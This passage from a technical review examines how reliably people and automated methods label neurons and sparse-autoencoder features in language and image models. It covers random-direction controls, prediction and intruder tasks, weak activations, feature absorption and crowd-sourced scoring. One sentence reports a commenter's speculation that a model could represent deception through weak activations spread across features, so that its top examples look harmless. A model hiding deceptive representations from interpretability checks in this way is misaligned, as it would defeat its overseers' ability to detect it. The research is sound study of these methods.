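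A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly in the neurons' top tens. One Quora question, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. These outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the furthest 10%.

Some of BERT's directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairings of a neuron with a word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairings, so most trends found in one collection did not hold across all four, but chance would produce that result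 for only about one pairing in 13 million. The words with the most trends were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which a rater would be unlikely to pick out from ten sentences.

The third cause is annotator error. The six annotators reported patterns at very different rates. One reported 23 in 40 sets (about 0.58 per set), and another reported 40 in 25 sets (1.6 per set). The paper gives the lowest rate as 0.56. Annotators could report several patterns for one set, and the paper does not show how many random sets each person saw, so these rates exaggerate the difference in judgment to an unknown extent. Still, over-reporting can't explain most of the result, because the same people agreed on a pattern far less often when the sentences were random.

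### A real pattern with a false label

The ten Quora questions at the top of neuron 221's list are about songs, so a rater who says so is right about those sentences. But it is a mistake to treat "song titles" as a claim about what the neuron responds to in any text. The pattern depends on the collection as well as the direction, and the label doesn't include the collection.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, after grouping patterns that meant the same thing. This average is hard to interpret because the main results cover 25 neuron sets, split across the collections as 5, 8, 6 and 6. If each set belongs to a different neuron, each neuron appears in only one collection, and the paper does not explain how this fits with an average taken across several.

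*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting patterns to subtle polysemanticity. On this reading, neuron 221 may respond to song questions, dated events and people taking things out of pockets, and each label is incomplete rather than false. A researcher could then look for everything the neuron responds to. But the random directions also produced clear patterns, so finding several unrelated patterns for one neuron doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron has several functions.

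Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test interpretations on more than one dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice in part. It checks that each group of top examples draws on at least two sections of the Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text, but notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron peaks only in certain contexts. Ranking the examples from each dataset separately is a stricter test, because in a combined ranking the dataset with the highest activations can fill the whole list.

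### Scrambling the network

A random direction in a trained network still reflects what the network has learned, including the clustering of similar sentences. To find out how much of a pattern comes from training, researchers need a network that has lost what it learned. Bricken and colleagues made one by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their small language model. This kept the distribution of weights the same but made their arrangement random. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model's activity and inspected the features.

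Many of these features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop, and they were easy to label. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

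Single-token features can still appear after the shuffling because every occurrence of a word enters the network as the same list of numbers, even though that list is scrambled. The label "span" may be accurate for such a feature, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. A clear label for a complex context is therefore better evidence of learning than an equally clear label for one word.

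This inspection was informal. The researchers knew the weights were random, and people who expect nonsense may give up on a difficult feature sooner. They gave no counts, but they published the features so readers could judge for themselves. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, also found that features from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even where automated scores were similar to those for trained models.

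*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such controls should be routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the photographs because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The paper recommends several kinds of randomised comparison, including random weights and random rotations, because each rules out a different explanation. For a feature label, random weights test whether the pattern depends on training, and random directions test whether it depends on that particular feature.

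### How far the BERT result carries

The samples were small, and Bolukbasi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their counts give 95% intervals of roughly 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The difference between neurons and random sentences is therefore clear, but the apparent tie between neurons and random directions is uncertain, since the data would also fit a difference of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90%, a study would need about 200 sets of each kind. The results also varied by collection. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern in only three of six neuron sets and two of six random-direction sets.

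The annotators were probably the paper's authors, since it uses the phrase "we annotated". They had already seen interpretations fail in pilot experiments. They did not know which sets were random, but the blinding may have been imperfect. They report that they seemed to annotate the same Quora sentences for several directions, and an annotator who recognised a sentence could have guessed that the set was not random.

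BERT is also an old model, and the study used one embedding for each sentence, whereas researchers now mostly label features that activate on individual tokens. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested that the illusion occurs there too. No published study appears to have repeated the blinded human comparison on a recent language model or on sparse autoencoder features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer work. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two open models from 2024 while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. They read the examples for some of the features and found coherent themes, such as words for kindness and other good human traits. But they had picked these features for their high automated scores and knew where they came from. In the version closest to a random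 direction, where random values fix the pattern that each feature responds to, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on the automated test, which also included weaker activations. These results suggest that random directions can produce clear features in newer models too, but the study didn't measure how often people would accept them.

People who label features today know they may see patterns that aren't there. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors judged 30 random features from each autoencoder, using evidence that included each feature's top 20 examples. They set a fairly high bar for calling a feature interpretable, but still expected that they had been overconfident about some polysemantic ones. Mixing in random directions, without telling the raters which they are, would show how often this happens.

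## Can people predict what activates a feature?

A prediction task can test whether people learn anything from a feature's examples. Raters study some of the examples and then guess how the feature responds to a new input. The recorded activation shows whether each guess was right, a check that isn't available when a rater only reports seeing a pattern in ten sentences. Raters don't have to name the feature, so the task doesn't also test how well they write labels.

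### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed a two-choice task to test how well people predict what activates a feature in an image model. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated a feature in GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. A participant saw nine photographs from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen, nine from the bottom on the other, and two new ones in the middle, one from each end of the ranking. The participant chose the new photograph that seemed to belong with the top nine, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the right answer. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

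Ten people who knew this kind of network each judged 45 features and chose correctly 92% of the time. Accuracy was 82% when the references were synthetic images computed to activate the feature as strongly or as weakly as possible. Without references it was close to 50%, so people could not work out the answer from the two photographs in the middle alone.

A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and people with no background in the subject. The number of reference photographs mattered more. Participants were right 73% of the time with one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones.

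Borowski and colleagues intended these figures as a rough upper bound and made the task as easy as they could. The strongly activating photograph in the middle always came from the top 110 of the 50,000. They also said that participants' correct answers often surprised them, and that they did not know how people had reached those answers.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested a finer distinction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different part of each with a plain square, placed to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the feature more strongly. Crowdworkers were right 60% of the time without references and 66% to 68% of the time with them. Always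 choosing the copy that left the main object in view would have scored 63%. The references added only six to eight percentage points, but their benefit would have looked more than twice as large if the results had been compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The largest experiment of this kind again used the original two-choice task. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses from crowdworkers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The responses covered 767 features in nine image models. Crowdworkers were right around 80% of the time when the references were photographs, and they were no more accurate on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet.

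They then repeated the task for two of the models with less extreme photographs in the middle. Accuracy dropped sharply when these photographs came from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, accuracy was already close to chance at around the 99th percentile. The features people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions, so a high score on the easy version is weak evidence that people can predict a feature's more ordinary activations.

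### Right answers by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that participants could often answer by ruling out one photograph. For example, if the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, a participant can pick the other without knowing what the feature responds to.

To test this, they repeated the task on two of the models from 2023, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry little or no information about what the feature responds to. If the task measured only understanding of the feature, participants should have been right half the time. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials).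 The 95% intervals, 58.1% to 62.0% and 51.3% to 55.9%, both exclude 50%.

Participants had scored 83% and 80% on these models with the proper references, so elimination accounts for only part of their success. Elimination does use real information about the feature, since the weakly activating photographs show what it responds to least, but a label is supposed to describe what the feature responds to most.

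Colin and colleagues argue that the control reverses the ranking of the two models. ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, but it beat its own baseline by 23 points, compared with about 27 for ViT-B/32. Subtraction is not the only way to adjust for a baseline, though. Suppose that a rater knows the answer on a share *k* of trials and otherwise does only as well as the baseline *g*. Accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives

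$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

*k* is 66% for ResNet-50 and 60% for ViT-B/32 when *g* is 50%, but about 57% for both when *g* is set to the measured baselines. The control therefore undermines the original ranking, but the evidence for the opposite ranking is weak.

Participants may also get some answers right by doing little more than visual matching. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants only which set of references fitted a photograph better, so they could answer without knowing anything about the network. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that chose whichever new photograph looked most like one of the nine strong references. For the early layers of ResNet-50, the program predicted people's choices moderately well, scoring up to 0.71 on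 a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did less well in later layers, where people may have been using more abstract similarities.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that participants could not answer by eliminating a wrong photograph. They trained sparse autoencoders on six image models. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and four were foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections and serve many purposes. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in each photograph. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from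 377 people.

Each click was scored on a scale where 50 is a spot with average activation and 100 is the strongest spot. The median score ranged from 71 for the foundation model DINOv2 to 86 for the larger of the two ordinary models. All four foundation models scored below both ordinary models, though two of them were less than a point below the smaller ordinary model.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, at an average of 3.68 out of 5, but were least accurate at locating them. Average confidence varied little between the models, and six models are too few to establish a general relationship between confidence and accuracy. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about judging a label by the rater's confidence.

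These tasks also have limitations. The researchers chose new photographs in which the feature mattered to the model's prediction, so participants had to say where it was active but never whether it was active. The correct location was also an estimate. When the researchers estimated it by a second method, the scores fell by 6 to 14 points, though the broad order of the models stayed the same. The researchers scored each description by using a separate model to measure how well it matched the same nine photographs the participant had seen. A description that fits only a feature's strongest examples would therefore score well.

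### Finding the odd passage out

For text, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an intruder task, in which a rater looks for the one passage out of five that does not belong. They trained four sparse autoencoders on different layers of SmolLM2, a small open language model, and divided each feature's activations into deciles. For each question, they picked one decile at random and drew four passages from it. The fifth passage, the intruder, activated some other feature but not the one being tested.

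Each passage was 32 tokens long. Highlighting marked the tokens on which the feature was active in the four real examples, and about the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The rater did not know which decile the examples came from. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Across 56 features, human raters found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. By the formula above, they knew about 56% of the answers overall. This is close to the 57% for the two image models, even though the raw scores of 65% and 80% are much further apart. The comparison is rough because the intruder task also covers weak activations and has no measured baseline like the one in the 2026 image study.

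The raters were Paulo and Belrose, who had also designed the task. They shuffled the features, but each one came up 10 to 20 times on average, so they could use what they had learned from earlier questions. Experts had no clear advantage in the image experiments, but that may not hold for text, and a study with outside raters would be more convincing.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, did the same task, starting afresh on each question. Its scores for the 56 features had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, which were mostly higher. Two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 on a set of 40 features, but each feature had only 3 to 5 questions, so a single answer could change its score by 20 to 33 points. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one of these raters' scores and 0.69 with the other's. High correlations mean that the raters found the same features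 easy or hard, but they could still have given different answers to individual questions.

Paulo and Belrose gave another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, a variant of the task in which all five passages activated the feature but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. The model identified the intruder 51% of the time when the other four passages came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one. When the four passages were weak and the intruder strong, its accuracy was around 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing. If each feature responded to one thing regardless of strength, accuracy should have been near 20% for every combination.

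The highlighting may have helped raters do the main task without understanding the feature. Random highlights tend to fall on scattered, unrelated words, and a rater might notice this without knowing what the other four passages have in common. Researchers could test this by showing raters four passages that each activate a different feature, along with one that has random highlights. If raters still picked out the randomly highlighted passage more often than chance (20%), the pattern of highlighting would be helping them identify it.

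A cue almost this simple explained most of the results in a biological version of the task. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied features of a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A language model identified the intruder among stretches of protein in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A rule based only on which amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) were highlighted identified it in 36.3%. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the judge noticed anything beyond a shared amino acid, although that is a real property of a feature. The study had no human raters, who might have paid more attention to the surrounding context.

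### What a right answer leaves open

When raters succeed at these prediction tasks, the examples must carry information that people can apply to new inputs. A rater's report of seeing a pattern cannot establish this. Success does not show that the feature is a natural unit of the network, however, because raters might do just as well with random directions. In BERT, the top sentences for random directions also shared clear themes.

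Choosing correctly also doesn't show that a rater could label the feature accurately, since raters never have to write a label. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably all show birds, so a rater who thinks it responds to birds, or to beaks, will usually choose correctly.

Even a sensible label can lose much of the information in the examples. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra predict which of two new images would activate a feature more strongly. The images in each pair were similar overall but differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature. For one model's features on a set of bird photographs, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 63% of the time when it used a description it had written from the top examples, 66% when it saw the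 top examples instead, and 73% when it also saw weakly activating examples. The ranking of the three conditions was the same in all eight combinations of image model and dataset, though the gap between descriptions and top examples was sometimes under one percentage point.

Jedryszek and Crook separately checked written descriptions of the 17 features that had passed the intruder task. A language model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers compared them with existing biological records. The amino acid named in the description matched the records every time, but the context, such as "binds zinc", matched in only 11 of the 16 cases they could test. Some of the other five may be true but too rare in the data to confirm. Even so, passing the intruder task did not guarantee an accurate description.

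Paulo and Belrose also compared their human scores with two automated scores that do depend on a written label. The correlations were 0.69 and 0.50, so features that people can recognise from examples tend to get labels that predict activation well, though there are many exceptions.

A direct test of a label would be to ask someone who has never seen the examples to predict activations from the label alone. Participants in the user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* made similar predictions, but they had already seen each feature's top images and written the label themselves, so they could have predicted well by remembering the images.

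These tasks also don't show how often the feature is inactive when the concept is present, because active inputs are far more common in the tasks than in ordinary data. Suppose a rater's idea of a feature fits 90% of the inputs that activate it and 10% of those that don't. In a two-choice task with one random input of each kind, the rater will pick the active input 90% of the time. Only the active input fits the idea in 81% of pairs, and in another 18% both or neither fit, so the rater guesses and is right half the time. But if the feature is active on one in 1,000 inputs in ordinary data, it will be active on fewer than 1% of the inputs that fit the rater's idea.

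Harder alternatives would expose more of these mistakes. A rater who thinks a dog feature responds to all animals would quickly make errors if the intruders were passages about cats and wolves, but seldom if they were random. Jedryszek and Crook recommend harder alternatives for proteins too, using intruders that share the highlighted amino acid and differ only in context.

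## How features behave below their strongest activations

A label that fits a feature's strongest examples usually fits its weaker ones less well, sometimes much less well. Templeton and colleagues labeled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge", but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, text at the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. Unless the label fits better at still lower activations, it is wrong at least half the time the feature is active. The human raters in Paulo and Belrose's intruder task also did worse on examples from lower activation deciles.

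### Scoring the range slice by slice

Bricken and colleagues designed their 2023 scoring study to include weaker activations. They felt that their earlier work had relied too heavily on the strongest examples, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to just one thing when only their strongest activations are examined. For each feature or neuron, the researchers divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled evenly from the intervals. Their annotator, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals, or about two and a half for each feature or neuron. The researchers had already excluded 11% of the dictionary's features, which were active on fewer than one token in a million or on none.

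Following the rubric, Jermyn first interpreted the feature using examples from every interval and the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next. He then scored five items.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the feature's effects on the next token fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether the effects that don't fit differ clearly in size from those that do | 0–1 |
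| How narrow the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because a feature whose effects all fit has no misfits to separate, so it scores zero on the fourth item.

The median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this judgment very subjective. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. Intervals near the top of a feature's range fitted his interpretations better than those lower down. Bricken and colleagues suggest this may be because the direction the SAE found lies at a slight angle to the ideal one. Unrelated inputs could then produce small activations, while only the concept itself would produce large ones.

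The total score measures this decline only roughly, because only five of the 14 points depend on whether the examples in an interval fit. If an annotator is fully confident in a narrow interpretation that matches the feature's effects on the next token, an interval in which none of the highlighted tokens fit could still score 9. Jermyn would probably have become less confident in such a case, but a median of 12 is better evidence that the features made sense overall than that their weak activations did.

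Jermyn, the only annotator, judged how well the examples fitted his own interpretation, using a rubric he had helped to write. He had seen examples from every activation interval before he settled on an interpretation, so he could choose one broad enough to cover the weakly activating examples. Someone who labels a feature from only its top 20 examples can't do this, so the fit of their label may fall faster as activations weaken than the fit of Jermyn's interpretations did.

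The equal-width intervals also make weak activations look rarer than they are. Suppose each interval contains half as many activations as the one below it. The lowest of the 11 intervals then holds about half of all activations, and the highest holds about one in 2,000. A label that fails only in the lowest interval fits ten of the 11 intervals but only about half the activations. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* asks Anthropic to show what share of activations each interval contains, which would let readers correct for this.

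### Specificity at each activation level

A simple program can recognise Arabic script, but it can't recognise passages about neuroscience or tourist attractions. To measure specificity for concepts like these, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family as Claude 3 Sonnet, a rubric for rating how well a passage matches a label. It rated roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, which the researchers had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "transit infrastructure" and "popular tourist attractions". They checked some of the ratings by hand.

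Claude 3 Opus rated all the passages with strong activations as highly consistent with the labels, and its ratings fell as activations weakened. Some passages with weak activations were still loosely related to the label. For example, the transit feature responded weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline, with different consequences for the label. If a feature's strength represents the model's confidence that a concept is present, the label is right and a weak activation means "possibly the Golden Gate Bridge". If the feature responds most to central examples and less to related ones, the label is too narrow, and "San Francisco landmarks and similar places" might be better. The through-holes look like an example of this. Interference from other features, or a flaw in the SAE,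 would make some weak activations noise that no label could describe. The label could also be slightly wrong at every activation strength, with the error noticeable only at weak ones. The ratings show that the fit declines, but not which of these explanations is correct.

A strict test can exaggerate how badly a label fits a feature's weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for DNA sequences and wrote a simple program to recognise them as strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the program and the feature often disagreed, which would normally count against the label. But when the researchers read a sample of the disagreements, all but two involved DNA in forms the program could not recognise, such as "TGG AGT", which it missed because of the space. Someone therefore has to read the apparent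 misfits to find out whether the label or the test is wrong.

### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about low specificity among the weakest activations, because they thought these probably mean little and that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They also observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

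The reply is reasonable for any single token. An SAE's reconstruction is a weighted sum, so removing a strong activation changes it more than removing a weak one. But weak activations are much more common, and their combined effect could still be large. Suppose a feature's activations follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common. The share of the total effect that comes from weak activations then depends on how quickly the effect grows with activation strength.

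| Part of the range | Effect proportional to activation | Effect proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 10% of activations | 33% | 60% |
| Next 40% | 52% | 37% |
| Weakest 50% | 15% | 3% |

Under either assumption, the weakest half contributes little, which supports Templeton and colleagues. The moderate activations just above it contribute between a third and a half of the total, and a list of the top 20 examples leaves them out too.

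Few measurements exist. The thresholding result concerns how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activity, which is only indirect evidence about behaviour. Templeton and colleagues give no figures for their claim about the largest activations. The forum commenter who suggested weighting activations by their strength gives none either, and adds that weak activations still matter. Researchers could settle the question without labels by removing activations one strength band at a time and recording how much worse the model's predictions become.

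The same commenter gives a reason to care about weak activations even if each has little effect. Suppose a feature in a later layer combines the Golden Gate Bridge feature with one for positive sentiment. A researcher who understands only the bridge feature's strong activations can explain the later feature only when the bridge feature is strongly active. The commenter also speculates that a model could represent deception through weak activations of several features at once, in which case each feature's top examples would look harmless.

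An activation can also be useful to the model without fitting the label. The DNA feature was active on part of "5'-", a prefix scientists write before a DNA sequence. The prefix is not DNA, so a strict rater would mark the activation as a misfit. But when Bricken and colleagues turned the feature off, the model became worse at predicting the sequence that followed. "DNA is here or about to start" would have been a better label.

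### When the concept is present but the feature is inactive

Finding the cases that a feature misses requires new text about the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that using the feature's label to choose this text can give ambiguous results, because the feature may respond to something narrower than its label suggests. If the feature doesn't activate on text that matches the label, the label could be too broad or the feature could be missing cases.

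Tian and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having a language model imitate a feature's examples directly. They had first tried also giving the model an automatically written description of the feature, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general and left out details found in the examples.

The main analysis used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each feature had 15 example passages. Ten were the passages that activated it most strongly, and the other five came from a sample weighted towards strong activations. Most features activated on most of the imitations of their example passages. Features' scores on an automated interpretability test correlated only weakly with their sensitivity (0.24).

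Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. The average ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 among SAEs with about 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 among those with a million. The larger dictionaries therefore missed around 14% of the imitations, about twice as many as the smaller ones. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven SAE designs, including one designed to solve problems with large dictionaries. The trend persisted when they compared features that were active equally often.

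The study probably overstates how well features cover their concepts. It counted any non-zero activation as a success, so a feature passed even if it responded very weakly to a passage that closely resembled its strongest examples. A monitoring system that ignores weak activations would miss more such passages. The study also filtered out rare features and those that needed long contexts, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature dictionary.

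Some of the imitations may have failed because the language model wrote them badly. Human judges rated only 62 unsuccessful imitations and 24 genuine passages, and found the imitations nearly as convincing. The four-point gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the study can't rule out that a sizeable minority of the imitations were poor. However, the judges rated only one of the 62 as unrelated to the feature, so bad imitations probably don't explain most of the failures.

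### Why a general feature skips special cases

Feature absorption, in which a narrow feature such as "algebra" takes over cases from a broader one, follows from how researchers train SAEs. To keep few features active at once, training typically penalises the sum of their activations. Suppose every text about mathematics adds one unit of activity along a direction *m*, and texts about algebra add a further unit along *a*, at right angles to *m*. An SAE with one feature for each direction would reconstruct an algebra text as

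$$1 \cdot m + 1 \cdot a$$

with activations that sum to 2. But the SAE can instead point its algebra feature along the diagonal between the two directions:

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{m + a}{\sqrt{2}} = m + a$$

The reconstruction is just as good, but the activations now sum to only about 1.41 because the mathematics feature is zero. Training therefore favours an algebra feature that also represents mathematics, and a mathematics feature that is inactive on algebra.

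The label "mathematics" would fit every activation of this feature, strong or weak, but a researcher who used the feature to find mathematical texts would miss all the ones about algebra.

Larger dictionaries contain more specialised features, so there are more opportunities for absorption. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Absorption may help explain why sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, but Tian and colleagues did not test how many of the misses they found were due to it.

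Neighbouring features can also divide a concept in ways few raters would guess. Bricken and colleagues labelled one feature "base64", after a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. It was inactive on single digits in base64 strings, which activated a different feature. Similarly, alongside a feature for Hebrew, another was active on the first part of the computer code for a Hebrew letter. In each case, the examples missing from one feature are among another feature's strongest activations.

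### Rating labels on all kinds of input

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, tested specificity and sensitivity together for neurons in two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They scored each label by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_c}$$

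*aᵢ* is the activation on image *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The *μ* and *σ* terms are the averages and standard deviations over all *N* images. The correlation falls if the neuron activates on images without the concept or doesn't activate on images that contain it.

Activations take little compute, but people have to judge whether each image contains the concept. The researchers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them 15 images at a time. At the rates they paid, having three people check one label against all 50,000 images would cost about $600.

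Rating a random sample would take less work but would often miss the concept. If the concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it. The researchers instead used importance sampling, choosing informative images more often and then correcting for that choice. The most informative images are those that contribute most to the sum above, and they typically activate the neuron strongly and contain the concept. To guess roughly which images contained the concept, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits an image.

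The method drew 80% of the images based on these guesses and 20% at random. It then weighted each rating to undo the uneven sampling, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counted a tenth as much. Because of the random share, no image could count more than five times as much as it would under random sampling. In the researchers' tests, importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about a thirteenth as many images.

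### How rater errors swamp a rare concept

Even a small rate of mistakes causes trouble when a concept is rare, because there are so many images in which someone can mark it by mistake. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), the same group estimated that raters were wrong 13% of the time. Suppose 100 images out of 10,000 contain a lizard, and a rater is equally likely to make a mistake on any image. The rater correctly marks 87 of the 100 lizards, but also marks 1,287 of the 9,900 other images. The share of "lizard" marks that are correct is

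$$\frac{87}{87 + 1287} \approx 6.3\%$$

The 2026 version, which tested ten neurons instead of five, reports an error rate of about 23%. With that rate, the same calculation gives 77 correct marks and 2,277 false ones, so only 3.3% of the marks are correct.

These mistakes would make a perfect label look poor. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the images that contain a lizard, so its true correlation with "lizard" is 1. If one rater judged every image, the measured correlation would be about 0.21 at an error rate of 13%, and 0.13 at 23%.

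The assumption that mistakes are equally likely on every image is probably too pessimistic. Few people would mark a lizard in a clear photograph of a kettle, and most mistakes presumably involve small, hidden or ambiguous objects. Oikarinen and colleagues tried letting the error rate vary between images and concepts, but the resulting estimates were slightly worse than those based on a single rate. They suggest that even nine ratings per image may be too few to estimate how hard each image is to rate.

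They dealt with the errors by collecting several ratings per image and combining them with Bayes' rule, which takes account of how rare the concept is. For a concept in 1% of images and a 23% error rate, the chance that the concept is really there depends on the number of raters who mark it:

| Ratings from three people | Chance that the concept is present | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three marks | 27% | present |
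| Two marks | 3.3% | present |
| One mark | 0.3% | absent |

A majority vote counts a concept as present after two marks, even when it is still very unlikely to be there. The Bayesian method instead records the probability that the concept is present. One version started with a 5% probability for every image, and the other started with SigLIP's estimate for each image and updated it with the human ratings.

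Combining ratings in this way cut the number needed per image to about a third. Together with importance sampling, it reduced the total cost for 1,000 labels from around $90,000 to $2,160. Each label received three ratings on each of 180 images. On a set of images with known contents, this design estimated a label's correlation with an average error of about 20% when it used SigLIP's estimates and 25% when it didn't. These estimates are too imprecise to reveal much about a single label, but good enough to compare labelling methods over 100 neurons in each model.

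### Which labels fitted best

The study compared five automated methods for labelling neurons. INVERT searches a dataset's categories for the best match. CLIP-Dissect finds a matching concept using CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model write a description from the most strongly activating images. MAIA is a language-model agent that can create and edit images to test possible labels. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but was limited to one concept in this comparison. The table gives each method's correlation, averaged over the two image models.

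| Method | Same starting probability for every image | Starting from SigLIP's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Linear Explanations came first on both measures, but part of its lead may be an artefact of the scoring. The version in the study learned its labels from SigLIP's predictions of which images contain which concepts, and a related SigLIP model then supplied the starting estimates for scoring those labels. Without those estimates, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either image model (p = 0.06 and 0.43), though it still significantly outperformed the other three methods. SigLIP's estimates made the scores more accurate in the test with known contents, but that test doesn't show whether they favour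 a method that learned from SigLIP.

Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit a neuron's whole activation range. They think MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did worse partly because they focus on highly activating images, which leads to overly specific labels. The labels from these two methods also varied more in quality. MAIA produced some excellent labels, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't tell a rater what to look for.

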